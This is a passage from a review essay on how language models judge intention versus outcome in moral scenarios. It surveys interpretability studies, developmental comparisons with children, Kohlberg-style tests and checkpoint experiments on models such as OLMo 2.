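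They compared the model's answer after the push with three others: its normal answer, its answer after an equally strong push in a random direction, and its answer after a push along a direction from a probe fitted to shuffled labels. A factor passed at a layer if the push succeeded on significantly more than half of the questions in each comparison (p < 0.01).

By this standard, pushing along either intention or obligation changed both responsibility and blame more than either control did, in all five models, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Of the 50 combinations of factor, model and judgment, 33 met the standard at 60% depth, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 at the final layer.

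This test is demanding because most answers had to move by at least one whole category. The p-values are somewhat too low because they were calculated as if questions about the same story were independent, a problem Lin calls pseudoreplication.

It is less clear that these directions represent intention. Just before the verdict, the hidden state contains information about the coming answer. Agents who act deliberately usually get more blame, so a probe fitted to intention could score well partly by detecting that the model is about to say "high". Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction would then raise blame even in a model that had never worked out whether the act was deliberate. The two control directions can't rule this out, because neither is particularly connected with blame. A direction from a probe fitted to the blame rating would be a more useful comparison.

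This objection applies less to pushes at the end of the prompt, because the model still has to write out its reasoning before it answers. Some of these pushes also passed, mostly in the Llama models, but the results varied a lot between factors and layers.

The experiments make it likely that these models hold information about whether an act was deliberate, and give some reason to think this information affects how much blame they assign. The evidence is weaker for Grace's belief. Probes detected foreknowledge less accurately than intention, and steering the Qwen models along the foreknowledge direction did not reliably change blame. As Yu and colleagues point out, a failed test doesn't show that a model ignores the factor.

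### What instruction tuning changes

Base models and their tuned versions have the same structure, so researchers can directly compare what goes on inside them. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* made this comparison to study the side-effect asymmetry that Joshua Knobe found in people. It used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. Each version of a model answered every scenario 283 times.

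The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

| | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier experiment, 22 people rated 20 of these scenarios. Their ratings averaged 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones, a difference of 3.15. The two smaller tuned Gemma models showed a similar difference, but the largest averaged 9.83 for harmful side effects and 3.76 for helpful ones, a difference of 6.07.

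Tuning clearly makes the asymmetry appear in these models' answers. It is less clear whether the base models lacked it. Their average ratings all fell between 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of side effect, and a model that picked numbers with little regard to the story would produce much the same result. A few scenarios with an obvious answer, such as one in which the agent sneezes and drops a vase, would show whether a base model can use the scale at all. The study's explanation is that predicting text doesn't require a model to judge consistently, while later training rewards consistent answers that people like and so brings out an asymmetry already latent in the text.

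The researchers then looked for the layers responsible. They ran a scenario through both versions of a model, replaced the tuned version's hidden state at one layer with the base version's, and ran the tuned version's remaining layers from there. At the most effective layer, the difference fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. They conclude that the asymmetry is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers.

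The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers. Each figure is the lowest that the researchers found across all the layers. A hidden state also carries forward the work of all earlier layers, so replacing it at layer 15 with the base model's state undoes everything that tuning changed in layers 1 to 15, not only what it changed in layer 15.

The checks on general ability also suggest that the patch undid much of the tuning along with the asymmetry. Accuracy on four standard tests fell by only about one percentage point on average, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, most of the way back to the base model's 42.6%. Its MMLU score rose from 53.4% to 59.3%, almost exactly the base model's score.

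The study shows that tuning can change how a bad outcome affects a model's judgment of intention. It doesn't measure how much intention counts when the model judges whether an act is wrong, because the only question was whether the agent acted intentionally. The agents also know what will happen, as in the story of the chairman, so none of the harms is accidental.

A model may blame Grace more after tuning than before when a story leaves her belief vague. The tuned model might give outcomes more weight, or it might only be more likely to infer that she meant to kill her friend. Giving both versions of the model all four stories, with her belief stated outright, would help tell these explanations apart.

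### Components that only look moral

A component can change a model's moral verdicts without being specific to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examined this in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, concentrating on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words.

The researchers started with pairs of short phrases, each followed by "is morally". The phrases in a pair differ by a few words, and one describes a better act than the other. The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from the better phrase's run into the worse phrase's run and measured how much the verdict changed. They used control phrases about neutral matters, such as the weather, to pick the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality.

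They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs that five annotators had checked. Some pairs were moral (comforting or mocking a crying child). Others involved prudence, manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste or the quality of evidence. The rest were descriptive, with no conduct to judge. Every pair appeared with and without the word "morally".

The heads seem to take part in judging what is good or bad generally, not only morally. They accounted for no more of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence. The ratio of the moral share to the other share was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Removing the heads weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by about a fifth, and by at least as much on the other norms as on the moral pairs. Without the word "morally", the heads were equally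 involved in phrases about luck, such as winning or losing a raffle.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a sum of a few recurring patterns, to search for patterns specific to moral phrases. The patterns they found responded mainly to the cue word "morally" at the end of the prompt. These patterns were 70% to 99% as active for descriptive phrases ending in that word, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as for real moral phrases, and nearly inactive for moral phrases without it.

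The choice of control phrases can make attention heads appear to respond specifically to moral content. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral phrases than on the original controls. But nearly all effects were larger with the moral prompts, by a factor of 2.25 on average. The factor fell to 1.03 when the researchers used non-moral norms in the same sentence frame as controls.

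The models represent specifically moral information. When given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", all 14 ranked the annotators' standard above the other four as the completion for 81% to 92% of the phrases. In seven of the eight models that the researchers tested further, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, and weakened other preferences less or not at all. This information therefore has only a small effect on the verdict, although it is easy to detect in the models.

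Tuning hardly changed which heads mattered. Across all heads, the effects in a base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with those in its tuned version, although their total size changed, by almost half in Llama 3.2 1B. This is consistent with the side-effect study, because tuning could change what passes through the heads while leaving their roles much the same.

None of these phrases sets an agent's intention against the outcome, but researchers looking for intention could make the same mistakes. A component that seems to represent malice might instead respond to the word "deliberately", or to anything bad. The fish story already rules out the first possibility, because its versions don't differ by any such word. To rule out the second, researchers need stories in which a belief changes what someone does but nobody deserves blame, such as a man who walks to a closed shop because he thinks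 it is open.

### A patching test with Marit's fish

The fish story would allow a fairly strict test of whether a model uses Marit's belief. In the accident she believes the food is in the left tub, and in the intentional harm she believes it is in the right one, while everything else stays the same. A researcher could run both versions and copy the model's activity at the words of the story from the intentional-harm run into the accident run. If the model's rating of the accident then rises towards its rating of the intentional harm, the copied activity carries something that affects the verdict.

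The copied activity may carry Marit's belief or only a sense that she is guilty. To find out which, the researcher can repeat the copying with a different question: "If Marit wanted to feed the fish, which tub would she use?" The story comes before the question, so the copied activity is identical for both questions. If it carries her belief, the model's answer should change from the left tub to the right one. If it carries only guilt, the answer about the tub will stay the same even though the rating will rise.

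The researcher should also copy activity from the accident into the neutral act, which differs only in where the food really is. Copying the activity that represents Marit's belief should not change the neutral act's rating, while copying the activity that represents the harm should raise it.

A model that passed the test on many stories would have a representation of what Marit believes, and its verdict would depend on that representation. The test would not show whether the model learned this from predicting text or from later training, so the researcher should run the test on the base and tuned versions of the same model.

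## Whether models can be compared with developing children

Someone who compares a language model with a child may be claiming one of three things. The weakest claim is that the model's answers match those of children of a certain age. A stronger claim is that models change in the same order as children, so that small or barely trained models judge mainly by outcome, and larger or more fully trained ones mainly by intention. The strongest claim is that models change in this order for the same reasons as children.

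To show that a model's answers match children's, researchers need to give it the tests that children took and check that it gets the same things right and makes the same mistakes. To show that models' judgments change in the same order as children's, they need to measure both the intention effect and the outcome effect in each of a series of models. To show that the reasons are the same, they would also have to alter whatever drives the shift in children, such as their grasp of false beliefs, and see whether models' judgments change in the same way.

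Research on grammar shows how models can learn skills in the same order as children but for different reasons. In *Language acquisition* (2023), 46 of 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, learned three grammatical skills in the same order as children. Three skills have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce about eight matches. But the 48 copies were repeated runs of one kind of model. If its design and training text fix the order, the 46 matches are closer to a single match, which would occur by chance one time in six. The models also improved at the three skills in parallel rather than one after another.

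### Twelve children's experiments given to LaMDA

*Comparing Machines and Children* tested whether a model's answers match children's. In 2023 the researchers rewrote twelve classic experiments as text and ran each ten times on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They changed the names, objects and made-up words because LaMDA had cited the original papers in a pilot. They considered LaMDA's lack of training on human feedback an advantage, because such training might have removed childlike mistakes.

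Two of the researchers and two blind coders scored the answers from 0 to 5. An irrelevant answer, an invented one or a failed control question scored 0. A humanlike answer that was less than 25% correct scored 1, and a completely correct answer scored 5. The scale therefore measures correctness, so a model that made exactly the mistakes of a three-year-old would get a low score, although it would resemble a child more closely than a model with a perfect score.

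Only one of the twelve experiments contrasts an accident with a deliberate act, and it concerns helping rather than blame. Someone drops an object by accident or on purpose, and the experiment tests whether LaMDA offers to help. Young children adjust their help to the person's intention. LaMDA scored 4.28 and 3.62 in two versions of the task, but it sometimes offered to help people who had dropped the object on purpose. A model built for conversation may offer help whenever someone mentions a dropped object.

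LaMDA got a perfect score on a version of the puppet show with a helper and a hinderer. Both puppets succeeded in what they were trying to do, so a judge who considered only outcomes would also have preferred the helper. The researchers suggest that the core of social and moral understanding may be learnable from language, but they base this on two experiments, neither of which tested judgments of accidents or failed attempts.

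The table gives some of LaMDA's scores, with the children's ages that the study lists for each task.

| Task | Children's age | LaMDA's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping count of objects that go behind a curtain | 5 months | 1.64 |
| Knowing which object someone is reaching for | 8–10 months | 1.98 |
| Preferring a helper to a hinderer | 18 months | 5.0 |
| Saying what someone expects to find in a misleading box | 3 years | 3.66 |
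| Saying where someone will look for a toy that was moved | 4–5 years | 3.74 |

LaMDA did worse on two tasks that babies manage than on two that children manage at three or later, so the researchers concluded that it did not follow a human developmental path. Turning the tasks into text may explain some of this reversal. Babies show what they expect by where they look, while LaMDA had to read about several birds flying behind a curtain and say how many were there. Margoni and Surian similarly argued that preschoolers may seem to fall behind babies only because preschoolers are given a harder test.

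LaMDA was already behind Google's newest models when the study came out, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The scoring problem would remain if someone repeated the study today.

### Kohlberg's stages measure something else

Most studies that assign models a moral stage use the theory of Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who built on Piaget's work. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and graded the reasons they gave. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, to other people's approval and the law at Stages 3 and 4, and to rights and general principles at Stages 5 and 6.

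Kohlberg's stages are separate from the shift from judging by outcome to judging by intention. Someone could excuse Grace at the lowest level because nobody would punish her, at the middle level because the law requires intent, or at the highest level because it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't know. Many children judge naughtiness mainly by intention by the age of eight, but studies using Kohlberg's scheme place most secondary-school pupils at the lowest level. A child can therefore complete the shift without leaving that level, and we can't tell from a model's stage how it would judge an accident.

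*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a questionnaire based on the stages. After each dilemma, the model reads twelve considerations and ranks the four most important. A consideration from Stage 5 or 6 earns 40 points if the model ranks it first, 30 if second, 20 if third and 10 if fourth, so a model that ranks such considerations first and third scores 60. The study uses five dilemmas from the original test and four new ones that no model could have seen. The human figures in the table come from earlier surveys.

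| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Junior high-school pupils | about 20 |
| GPT-3 | 29.8 |
| Senior high-school pupils | about 30 |
| Ranking at random | 30.6 |
| College students and average adults | 40–46 |
| Graduate students | 53–63 |
| GPT-4 | 55.7 |

A program that ranks at random scores about the same as a senior high-school pupil, so a score near 30 can't identify a moral stage. GPT-3 often just picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Younger pupils score below chance because they consistently prefer reasons from the lower stages. A model that resembled them would also score clearly below chance, and none of the seven models did.

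The scores did not rise steadily with size or date either. The July 2023 version of ChatGPT scored lower than the December 2022 version, and Llama 2 Chat scored higher than GPT-3.5, which had more than twice as many parameters. GPT-3 also answered a simpler prompt because it could not follow the one the other models got.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, had 13 newer models write out their reasoning about six dilemmas. Other language models assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses, placing 86% at Stage 5 or 6 and 10% at Stage 4. About 20% of human adults are at Stage 5 or 6, and about half are at Stage 4. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but the model averages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17.

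Kasat and colleagues believe that training on human preferences taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without any development behind the talk, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They have better evidence that the models talk this way than that no development lies behind it. All 13 models had finished training and none was a base model, so finding no early stages among them is a bit like finding no childhood stages among adults. Without base models, the study also can't show that the later training produced the high scores.

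Kasat and colleagues also argue that the models do not respond to the details of a problem, because each model got nearly the same stage on every dilemma. But someone who argues from rights about both theft and lying would be at the same stage both times and could still have thought carefully about each. The scoring is also in doubt, because nobody checked it against human coders, and the language models that scored the answers may have given higher stages to impressive wording. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk, as well as the risk that the highest stages closely resemble what the later training rewards.

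### What a model's "age" hides

In *CogLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) went further and calculated an age for each model. They wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities from Piaget's general theory of how thinking develops. They gave some of these questions to people aged 6 to 20 and used 141 valid questionnaires to build and check a formula that converts scores into ages. In the table, 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Constancy means knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

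| | Calculated age | All questions | Constancy | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 6.5 | 15.5 | −4.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 14.1 | 54.6 | 52.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.1 | 64.0 | 92.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | 20.0 | 84.7 | 96.0 | 59.4 |
| Human adults | 21.5 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 95.6 |

The formula that converts test scores to ages gave OPT, an early open model from Meta, an age of six and a half. But OPT did no better than guessing on whether a ball covered with a cloth is still on the table, which normally developing six-year-olds know. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the formula put at sixteen, was worse at planning than OPT. The formula describes how scores relate to age in people, so it gives a misleading age for a model whose abilities relate to each other differently.

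Overall scores rose with model size and generally fell from Piaget's earlier stages to his later ones, which Wang and colleagues see as consistent with human development. But questions for the later stages are also longer. Planning questions average 78 tokens, while questions about the two earliest abilities average 19 or fewer. None of the ten abilities involves weighing intention against outcome, so even an accurate estimate of a model's developmental age would not predict its verdict on Grace.

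Newer models still have uneven abilities. *Profiles of Mind* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, gave tests of cognitive development to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. All four got perfect scores on language, and two outperformed university students in mathematics and causal reasoning, but all did poorly on visual and spatial tasks.

### What models learn first

The studies of stages and ages compare different finished models. A small model isn't a younger version of a large one, because it may never learn what the large one learns. Checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved during training, give better evidence of the order in which a model learns things. A few developers publish them, including Ai2 for its OLMo models.

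The study closest to a test of the childhood shift is about false beliefs. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave 192 short passages to checkpoints of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, an older family of open models. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for "garage" and "fridge". In other versions, David sees Marta move the wine, or the last sentence describes him looking for it without using the word "thinks".

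Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, and only late in their training on text. The smallest OLMo 2 model stayed near chance despite training on a great deal of text. Pythia models of every size, trained on about a tenth as much, also stayed near chance. The 13-billion model generally learned where the wine was before it learned where David would look for it.

The two larger OLMo 2 models were poor at tracking beliefs. In the test story, Marta moves the wine to the fridge, and the models predict where David will look for it. When David had not seen the move, they beat chance only if the last sentence contained "thinks". Without that word they did worse than chance, because they predicted that he would look in the fridge. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "thinks" also shifted answers towards the old location when David had watched the move, and even when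 the question was about Marta. The model may have learned that people described as "thinking" something are usually wrong. Later training clearly improved its answers about David's false belief when the word was missing, but did not remove the effect of "thinks". *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), which examined 50 checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model, also found that scores on true and false beliefs diverged during training.

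If a model learns to track facts before it learns to track beliefs, a partly trained model might register that Marit's fish died but miss that she mistook the poison for food. It would then condemn her because of the outcome, and excuse her later in training, once it could track her belief. This is a reason to expect models to shift from judging by outcome to judging by intention, as children do, but Rivière and colleagues did not ask for moral judgments.

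Research on moral language has also used checkpoints, though not to compare intention with outcome. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fitted probes to 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could already separate sentences with a morally loaded word, such as "betrayed", from neutral ones. Only after about 5,000 steps could a probe separate sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as a pair in which a girl lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him.

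Reblitz-Richardson warns against reading too much into this order, because the sentences that probes separated earliest were also the easiest to separate by their words alone. A different test gives better evidence that the model learns to use context. The sentence pairs are of four kinds, which vary the motive, the consequence, the target or the people's roles. Probes fitted to three kinds and tested on the fourth improved from about 55% to 82% accuracy by step 9,000, well above the 60% that a word count achieved.

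This result also means that the probe only partly distinguishes motives from consequences. It may detect that something in the sentence is bad without showing whether the motive or the result is bad. No sentence in the study pairs a good motive with a bad result, as in an accident, so the study can't show which of the two counts for more at any point in training.

### Comparing the causes

Some explanations of the childhood shift carry over to models better than others.

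The comparison with children is strongest for trouble with false beliefs, because a partly trained model could easily miss an agent's mistake, as some children do. But models learn very differently from children. Rivière and colleagues note that models don't beat chance until they have been trained on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

Immature inhibitory control has no obvious counterpart in language models. A model learns mostly from text that adults wrote, and nothing in its training clearly corresponds to a first response that it gradually learns to hold back. A long story or an implied belief might still make the judgment harder for a model, as a second task does for adults. Researchers could test this by adding neutral sentences between Marit's belief and the question. If the outcome effect grew even though the model could still identify Marit's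 belief correctly, the model would be more like a child who knows what the agent wanted but condemns him anyway. However, the model might only be giving more weight to the last part of the text.

Cushman and colleagues propose that children learn to judge naughtiness by intention and then extend this to punishment. If models develop the same way, the effect of intention should grow earlier in training for judgments of wrongness than for judgments of punishment, and asking a model about wrongness before punishment should make it punish accidents less. A gap between the two judgments in a finished model would not be enough to show this development, because adults have the same gap and the model could have copied it from their writing.

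The versions of the fish story in which Marit reads both labels twice make it easy to test whether suspected carelessness affects judgments of her. But suspected carelessness doesn't explain why children judge less by outcomes as they get older, so finding that it also affects models' judgments would do little to support the analogy between models and children.

The U-shaped account is the least useful for comparing models with children, because it starts with babies who seem to care about intentions before they can talk. Models have no such period, and a checkpoint that has not yet learned language can't show a preference between helpers and hinderers. LaMDA's perfect score came from a fully trained model, so it isn't evidence of an equivalent early stage.

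### An experiment with saved checkpoints

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have given the four types of story to successive checkpoints of a language model. The experiment could be run on existing open models. OLMo 2 13B is a better choice than the 1-billion-parameter model, because a model that never learns to track characters' false beliefs can hardly show a shift towards judging by intention. Most of the checkpoints should come from before instruction tuning, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that base models already distinguish several kinds of moral concern.

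Early checkpoints can't follow instructions or use a rating scale, but they can complete a sentence. The researchers could end each story with "What Marit did was" and compare two possible next words:

score = log₂ [p("wrong") / p("fine")]

Rivière and colleagues compared the two locations of the wine in the same way. Researchers could use a separate ending, such as "Marit deserves to be", to compare "punished" with "forgiven". A checkpoint may assign a higher probability to "fine" just because the word is more common, but this bias cancels out if it is constant, as it does with a rating scale. Researchers should still try several pairs of words, in case one pair gives unusual results.

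The table shows two invented models whose effects are the same at the end of training.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, outcome effect | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 1, intention effect | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Model 2, outcome effect | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 2, intention effect | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model 1 changes in the order that Piaget described, but Model 2 does not. In Model 2, intention counts for twice as much as outcome as soon as either has any effect, and further training strengthens both effects without changing that ratio. The difference between attempts and accidents rises from the middle to the end of training in both models (from −2 to 2 in Model 1 and from 1 to 2 in Model 2), so a researcher who looked only at that difference might report a shift towards intention in each.

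Controls for general language ability would help explain such patterns. At every checkpoint, the researchers should ask the model what happened to the fish and which tub Marit thought held the food. They should also include sentences with the same form but no moral content, such as one about whether a piano is "heavy" or "light". If the intention effect appears only when the model can answer the question about the tub, the change probably comes from understanding beliefs rather than from a new way of judging people.

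A low score early in training may also reflect trouble answering questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), base models did much worse than chat models on direct moral questions, and one was barely above chance. A method that drew out the base models' own judgments without human labels raised their performance to match or exceed the best alternatives. Like a preschooler, the same model can look ignorant or competent depending on how researchers question it.

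Small technical choices can create false stages as well. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracked how a model arranges six kinds of moral concern internally, using the same 37 checkpoints as Reblitz-Richardson. An early version of the analysis showed jumps every 5,000 training steps. These jumps came from the random numbers used to fit the probes and vanished when the researchers held those numbers constant. In the corrected analysis, the arrangement formed within the first 2,000 to 5,000 steps and then changed slowly.

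A single training run, like a single child, cannot show whether an order of development is typical. Researchers would need several runs with different random seeds and preferably different training text, which is expensive for a model large enough to track others' false beliefs.

To find evidence about causes, researchers would have to change what the models learn from. They could train one copy on ordinary text and another on the same amount of text with most remarks such as "she didn't mean to" removed. If the second copy still followed beliefs about wine and fish but went on judging Marit by outcome, talk about excuses would be a likely cause of the shift in models. This would not show that such talk has the same role in children, and researchers could not test that by depriving children of it.
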